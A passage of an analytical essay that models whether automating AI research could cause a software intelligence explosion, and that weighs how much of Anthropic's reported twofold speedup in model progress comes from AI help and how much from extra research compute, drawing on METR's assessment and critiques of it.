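F is research effort from the CES function, with AI researchers included in labor, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects new discoveries. As algorithms improve, proportional improvements get easier to find if φ is above 1 and harder if it is below 1. Whitfill and Wu hold human staff and all hardware fixed and ask when the growth rate of A would rise without limit.

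- **σ below 1.** Research effort hits its ceiling, so more AI researchers eventually add nothing. Growth can explode only if φ is above 1. But then human researchers alone could have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.
- **σ equal to 1.** Each 1% rise in AI labor raises research effort by (1 − γ)%, where γ is the weight on compute. The condition is φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1.
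- **σ above 1.** AI labor can eventually stand in for compute completely, so the weight drops out and the condition is φ + λ > 1.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates these exponents for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using published papers as a proxy for research input. Chan and colleagues average the results to λ = 1.40 and φ = −0.01. With σ above 1, λ + φ is 1.39, which exceeds 1, so progress explodes. With σ equal to 1 and a two-thirds weight on compute, the sum falls to 0.46. With σ below 1, only φ counts, and it is far below 1.

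Chan and colleagues calculate that if compute is left out, each doubling of software quality would make progress 1.31 times as fast, and progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. If compute has a two-thirds weight and σ is 1, each doubling would instead make progress about 31% slower. The lab's progress would still speed up a lot when the AI researchers first arrived, but the speedup would fade.

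A λ of 1.40 is suspicious because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery, and Whitfill and Wu cap λ at 1. Ho and Whitfill therefore focus on the ratio of λ to 1 − φ, the "returns to research". Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, and anything above 1 means acceleration if labor is the only input. When σ is 1, compute's two-thirds share divides the returns by three, and all the central estimates fall below 1.

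This contradicts Davidson, who writes that with ρ = 0 (equivalent to σ = 1), the returns look "comfortably good enough" for an explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had found that AI software was improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing, with returns from 1 to 4. Dividing that range by three gives 0.3 to 1.3, so even with no hard ceiling, an explosion would need returns near the top of Forethought's range.

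Forethought can get around the compute limit by arguing that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. In Whitfill and Wu's conditions, A multiplies the AI researchers but not research compute, which stays in physical units. If A multiplied both, doubling A would double both inputs and hence research effort, whatever the value of σ. The condition would be φ + λ > 1 in every case, and the compute limit would disappear from the long-run calculation.

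Better algorithms let a lab run more experiments on the same hardware only if researchers can learn as much from an experiment that uses less compute. In the near-frontier version, efficiency gains don't add experiments when hardware is fixed. With σ near zero in that version, a software intelligence explosion needs φ above 1. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether experiments that use less compute are as informative. They note that very small runs already allow some extrapolation, and that more research could improve it.

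None of these conditions accounts for the time that research takes. Training runs can last three months or more, and some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill note that the standard growth model implies that enough researchers would make infinite progress almost immediately, but no number of brilliant researchers could finish their research in five minutes. Knowing that the condition for an explosion is met would therefore help little in predicting how fast its early stages would go.

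### Dividing chips between AI researchers and experiments

A lab with AI researchers has to decide how many chips should run them. For the invented lab, the best division follows from the rule that the last chip should add as much research effort in either use. If all 1.2 million chips ran AI researchers, there would be 24,000 of them for every human. With equal weights, the best ratio works out at

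chips for experiments ÷ chips for AI researchers ≈ 24,000^(1 − σ)

| σ | Best share of chips for AI researchers | Research effort compared with humans only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 5% | ×4.7 |
| 0.83 | 16% | ×11 |
| 0.91 | 29% | ×25 |
| 1 | 50% | ×77 |

The more strongly labor and experiments complement each other, the fewer chips the lab should give to AI researchers, because a small number of chips already supplies more labor than the experiments can use. If AI researchers needed a tenth as much compute to run, their best share of chips at a σ of 0.83 would fall from 16% to 11%. A low share would therefore not mean that AI researchers were unimportant.

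Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* gives AI researchers a similarly low share of compute. His leading lab spends 4% of its total compute, which includes serving customers, on running AI researchers in 2026 and 6% throughout 2027. The share for experiments rises from 6% in 2026 to 14% in early 2027 and 35% by the end of that year. Dean keeps the share for AI researchers at 6% because the lab would otherwise have plenty of research labor but too little compute for experiments. By the end of 2027, running AI researchers uses 15% of the compute split between them and experiments, about what the invented lab would choose at a σ of 0.83.

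But in the forecast, AI researchers also make progress 50 times faster in the third quarter of 2027 and 2,000 times faster in the fourth. The ceiling is 32 at a σ of 0.83, and even at 0.91 it is 1,024. Dean doesn't use the CES function, and he expects the AI systems to become far more intelligent than people, which a count of copies doesn't capture. Still, a lab that can speed up research 2,000-fold with a given amount of compute is hardly short of experiments, so the allocation is hard to reconcile with the speedup. The two might be consistent if better algorithms greatly reduced the compute that experiments need.

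Dean calls his compute shares a best guess, and some already look doubtful. He gives experiments only 4% of OpenAI's compute in 2024 and training runs 40%, whereas Epoch AI estimated that final runs took about a tenth of research compute that year. Part of the difference must be labeling, since much of what Dean counts as training would count as experiments by the definition used here. Anthropic's figure for AI-driven work in July 2026, 12% of R&D compute, would be around 8% of its total compute, twice the share Dean gives AI researchers for 2026. If the 12% includes experiments that the AI systems launched, the share used to run the systems themselves was smaller.

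*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* makes the opposite simplification by assuming that all compute runs AI researchers and none goes to experiments or training. In this model, progress is limited by research tasks that only humans can do. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency is the research output of each chip on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough for an intelligence explosion. Improving capability alone spreads the same AI workforce over more tasks, and if only efficiency improves, the human-only tasks still limit progress.

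The paper measures capability and efficiency each as a return, with 1 as the threshold. The return is 3.45 for capability, based on the growing length of tasks AI can complete. The return for efficiency is 1.07, which is efficiency growth of 0.92 a year divided by growth in research staff of 0.86, both in natural logarithms. When the paper draws the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both returns exceed 1 in 49% of draws. According to the paper, this 49% is not the probability of an explosion. Uncertainty about efficiency growth accounts for nearly half of the uncertainty in the outcome.

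If experiment compute were added to the model with a σ of 1 and a two-thirds weight, the returns would fall by a factor of three, to about 0.36 for efficiency. An explosion would then require an efficiency return above 3 in the original model, but 97.5% of the draws fall below 2.52. The 49% would shrink to almost nothing, unless better algorithms also reduced the compute that experiments need.

A simpler model from the same debate holds total compute constant and assumes that better ideas make both compute and researchers more effective. A lab can shift compute between AI researchers and experiments, but the model assumes the split reaches an equilibrium without calculating what it is. The result depends almost entirely on how much new ideas improve AI researchers, which nobody has measured.

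| Model | Chips for AI researchers | Chips for experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Dean | 6% of all compute in 2027 | 14% rising to 35% of all compute in 2027 |
| Whitfill and Wu | A fixed amount | A fixed amount |
| *Efficiency vs Capability* | All compute in the model | None |
| Simple constant-compute model | An unspecified equilibrium | An unspecified equilibrium |
| Cunningham and colleagues | A separate input, with no data on its size | A separate input |

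Cunningham and colleagues estimate the effect of more capable AI on a lab's research effort by multiplying two numbers. The first is the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, which by their cost-share rule measures how much AI labor adds to research effort. The second is a factor for model quality, which they put at 0.15 to 0.3. On their capability index, a lab that spends 10% of its research budget on AI researchers would gain 0.015% to 0.03% in research effort for each 1% improvement in its models. At 50%, it would gain 0.075% to 0.15%. The estimate therefore depends on the share of spending, which a lab could work out from its job logs and accounts, but no lab has published its share.

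## Dividing credit for faster progress between AI and compute

Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Over the same period, its researchers have gained better AI help and more chips. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, credits most of the speedup to AI. One critic thinks almost half of that credit belongs to research compute.

### METR's assessment

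A METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff spent August 12 to October 29, 2026 at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They published their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5.

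The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% range is 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analyzing the data give 1.1 to 2.9. The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. This is either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its speedup, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's overall estimate is "around twice" as fast, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

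METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025, when the speedup began. The public version omits METR's reasons for the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this was to protect information that could help other developers move faster. Outsiders can partly check the speedup against public benchmark scores, but they can't check the 80% estimate.

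A change in training methods, rather than AI researchers or extra chips, may explain why Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026 that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch AI index also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. AI agents were too weak then to have caused that speedup, and Anthropic may have made the same change in training methods a year later. METR's view that other factors mattered at first is compatible with this explanation. But OpenAI's faster pace lasted well beyond the initial change, so the fact that Anthropic's has lasted a year doesn't show that AI is sustaining it.

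The division of credit also matters for Anthropic's safety rules, which set a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI automating research rather than more compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of that report had a central estimate just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

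### What METR ruled out

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Experiment compute could still have contributed, because a lab could double its experiments without training bigger models.

METR forecast no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of a critique discussed below. Experiment compute could still have grown a lot over the past year, since a lab that keeps buying chips may never run short of them. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so readers can't see what METR's forecast assumed about purchases.

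One employee quoted in the critique said researchers were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Another said people could "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked. Testing ten ideas instead of one takes about ten times the compute, unless the experiments get smaller.

### From researcher productivity to progress

Dividing the credit requires a formula for how labor and compute combine. The one most used in this debate comes from Ryan Greenblatt, who set it out in April 2026 in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

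research progress = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

This is the CES function with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1. The exponents add up to 1 because Greenblatt assumes that if researchers worked X times as fast and had X times the experiment compute, progress would be X times as fast. He chose 0.55 and 0.45 by judgment rather than by fitting them to data. He also finds 0.7 and 0.3, or 0.3 and 0.7, somewhat plausible. He trusts the formula only for increases of less than about 30-fold.

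The formula gives the speed of research on algorithms, which is only part of AI progress. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and a third to larger training runs, so a speedup in research counts for two thirds:

overall speedup = ⅔ × research speedup + ⅓

He wrote the post in response to Anthropic's statement that its Mythos Preview model had made employees about four times as productive. Taken literally, that would have these effects:

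| Exponent on labor | Research speedup from 4× labor | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.55 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.7 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

The exponent alone decides whether fourfold productivity would double the pace of progress. With 0.55, doubling it takes a labor speedup of about 5.3.

Greenblatt doubted the fourfold figure, partly because nobody outside Anthropic knew what it meant. Employees might mean that AI is as useful as working four times as many hours without it, or as useful as having four times as many colleagues, which would help much less than the extra hours. Or they might mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This reading gives the largest numbers, because people use AI for jobs they would never have done by hand. On the first definition, Greenblatt guessed about 1.55, which would speed up overall progress by only 18%.

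Code output gives a second estimate of the labor speedup. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa converts this into a labor speedup of 8^0.5 = 2.8, assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI has sped up nothing else. Putting 2.8 into Greenblatt's formula gives a research speedup of 1.77.

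The 2.8 speedup hardly depends on how easily coding and other research work can replace each other. If they are strong complements (σ = 0.5), researchers shift much of their time from coding to other work, so producing eight times the code requires each hour of coding to yield 23 times as much. The overall speedup is then 2.75. If they are substitutes (σ = 2), researchers spend 83% of their time coding, each hour yields only 4.8 times as much, and the speedup is 2.91.

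The quality of the code matters more. Anthropic itself says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote code that was perhaps 1.8 times as long, though the range was wide. Correcting for this and for AI helping most with unimportant code, Kwa gets a speedup of 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also be writing code that adds little to their research. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and he says others at METR disagree.

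Kwa calculates that a labor speedup of 3.5 would bring Anthropic to its twofold threshold, but that speedup would double only research progress. Anthropic's threshold is for overall progress, and if a third of that comes from larger training runs, the relevant number is Greenblatt's 5.3.

Staff surveys are weaker evidence than code. In METR's early-2025 trial, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In a May survey of AI use, METR (2026) notes that surveys have tended to find larger gains than field experiments. The same month, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, its coarse questions and their framing. By the autumn, according to Cotra, Anthropic staff were informally reporting a 12-fold gain.

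Random assignment avoids asking people what they would have done without AI. METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours of working time to make a model-training script run faster, with either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. This is the gain from one model to the next on a single engineering task, so it can't be used directly in Greenblatt's formula, which uses the gain across all of a researcher's work.

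### Tadepalli's objection

All these calculations hold compute on its usual path and measure AI's effect on labor. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, published on November 28, that compute would not have stayed on that path. If AI makes researchers more productive, each extra chip becomes more valuable to the lab, so the lab buys more chips.

Greenblatt's formula can be used to calculate how much more compute a lab should buy when AI increases its research labor. Suppose AI multiplies research labor by u and the number of researchers stays the same. Without more compute, progress becomes u^0.55 times as fast. One more chip adds 0.45 × progress ÷ compute, so the progress it adds also rises by a factor of u^0.55. If chips still cost the same and the lab values progress as much as before, it should buy more compute until the last chip adds only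 as much progress as it used to. That happens when compute has also risen by a factor of u, because progress is then u times as fast and progress divided by compute is back to its original value.

If AI doubles research labor, for example, the lab also doubles its research compute. The extra labor makes progress 2^0.55 = 1.46 times as fast, and the extra compute makes it 2^0.45 = 1.37 times as fast, so together they double the rate of progress. Because the two effects multiply, it is natural to divide the credit in proportion to their logarithms, which gives labor 55% and compute 45%. Applying this split to the 80% that METR attributes to AI gives 44% for AI and 36% for compute. The remaining 20% belongs to the other factors that METR allows for.

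If overall progress became 1.9 times as fast, METR's 80% means that AI sped it up by a factor of about 1.7. Tadepalli's 44% means that AI's help to researchers, without the extra compute, sped it up by a factor of about 1.3.

If he is right, researchers have also gained less from AI than Cotra thinks. She estimates that doubling overall progress requires finding better algorithms two to three times as fast. If labor and compute are equally important and compute stays on its earlier trend, the labor speedup must be the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. She raises this to perhaps 10 because new ideas get harder to find as progress speeds up, and notes that it is close to the 12-fold gain that staff report. But if compute rises in step with labor, a labor speedup of 2 to 3 times is enough, before adjusting for ideas getting harder to find. Kwa's estimate from code falls in this lower range, although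 it describes a period some months before METR's visit ended.

### How the split depends on the assumptions

The weakest assumption is that each chip costs the same no matter how many the lab uses. A lab gets extra research compute by renting more chips, often at a higher price, or by taking chips away from training and serving customers. If the cost of one more chip rises as the lab expands, the lab stops adding chips sooner, and AI deserves more of the credit.

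The same reasoning gives the size of the effect. If AI multiplies labor by u, compute rises by a factor of u^s, where

s = 0.55 ÷ (0.55 + σ × log₂ m)

Here m is the factor by which the marginal cost of compute rises each time the lab doubles its compute. AI's share of the joint effect is 0.55 ÷ (0.55 + 0.45 × s). When σ is below 1, the formula is an approximation that is most accurate for small changes.

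| Marginal cost per doubling of compute | σ | Compute's response, s | AI's share of the joint effect | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | any | 1 | 55% | 44% |
| ×2 | 1 | 0.35 | 78% | 62% |
| ×2.5 | 1 | 0.29 | 81% | 64% |
| ×2.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 73% | 58% |
| ×4 | 1 | 0.22 | 85% | 68% |
| ×4 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 78% | 62% |
| No extra compute at any price | any | 0 | 100% | 80% |

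Tadepalli reports that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration from AI and compute combined only if the marginal cost rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling, which matches the fourth column. If other factors produced a fifth of the total acceleration, that 80% is only 64% of the total, and AI's share of the total reaches METR's 80% only if Anthropic bought no extra research compute.

AI's share is lower when researchers and chips are stronger complements. When researchers can do little without chips, the lab is willing to pay more for each additional chip, so it buys more of them despite the rising price. Tadepalli finds that with complements AI's share stays under 75% even if the marginal cost quadruples with each doubling. In the formula above, this requires a σ of about 0.4.

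Anthropic might also have been slow to move compute into research. Then s is low for organizational reasons, and AI gets 80% of the joint effect if the lab has made less than a third of its optimal adjustment. Tadepalli would be "shocked" if that were still true after a year, since he thinks labs review their compute allocation every month. The premium Anthropic paid for short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 suggests that it was in a hurry to get more, but also that its marginal cost was rising, which supports METR's side. It is not known how much of that compute went to research.

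The exponents matter as much as the cost. If compute rises in step with labor, AI's share of the whole acceleration is simply 80% of the exponent on labor:

- **0.9:** AI gets 72%.
- **0.7:** AI gets 56%.
- **0.55:** AI gets 44%.
- **0.3:** AI gets 24%.

Tadepalli considers a labor exponent of 0.9 implausible because labs spend more on research compute than on staff, and under the cost-share rule each input's exponent should match its share of spending. Compute made up at least 65% of Anthropic's research budget in the first half of 2026, which would put the labor exponent at 0.35 or less and AI's share of the credit at 28% or less. But if good researchers are hard to find at any salary, a lab has fewer of them than it would like, and its spending understates how much labor matters. Running AI researchers also uses compute, and that spending should count as labor in the formula.

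### Two meanings of credit

Tadepalli suggests that his numbers can be reconciled with METR's if METR credited AI with the effect of the extra compute, on the grounds that the compute was useful only because AI had made researchers so much more productive. In that case, the 80% and the 44% measure different things.

If Anthropic had never had AI systems capable of doing research, it would also have had little reason to buy the extra chips. By METR's figure, its models would then have improved only about 1.1 times as fast as before. If it had kept the AI systems but held research compute to its old growth path, the speedup would have been about 1.5 instead of 1.9. The second comparison is the relevant one for anyone thinking of limiting compute, so Tadepalli sees his result as support for the AI Futures Project's proposal to cap research and training compute. Under such a cap, however, progress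 would still be about 1.5 times as fast as before, at least in its first year.

### Compute per researcher before and after

The two accounts imply different paths for compute per researcher. If Anthropic's research compute stayed on its old path, the ratio should have kept rising at its old rate after October 2025. If compute rose in step with AI-boosted labor, the ratio should have risen above that path by the same factor as labor. That factor is about 1.7 for the 80% of a 1.9-fold speedup that AI and compute are supposed to explain together.

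The public estimates calculated earlier show no such jump. Anthropic's research compute per employee grew about 1.5-fold a year from 2023 to 2025 and at about the same rate from 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, when it reached about 270 H100-equivalents. Tadepalli's account would put it at about 440. This is some evidence against his account, but the range for that quarter is 180 to 500, which includes 440. The estimates also assume that research took two thirds of compute spending in both 2025 and 2026, so they would not show a shift of chips from customers to research, which is one way he expects the lab to have responded.

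Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing quarterly figures back to March 2024, when METR's baseline begins. The figures would need to cover chip-hours spent on experiments, chip-hours spent running AI systems that do research, and the number of research staff. The two kinds of chip-hours have to be separate because Greenblatt's formula would count compute for running those AI systems as labor, and a large rise in it would favor METR's account. Timing would help too, because if experiment compute per researcher jumped before Anthropic's researchers had much better AI tools, the extra chips can't have been a response to those tools.

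METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between capabilities and safety, which would have addressed part of this question. Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion.
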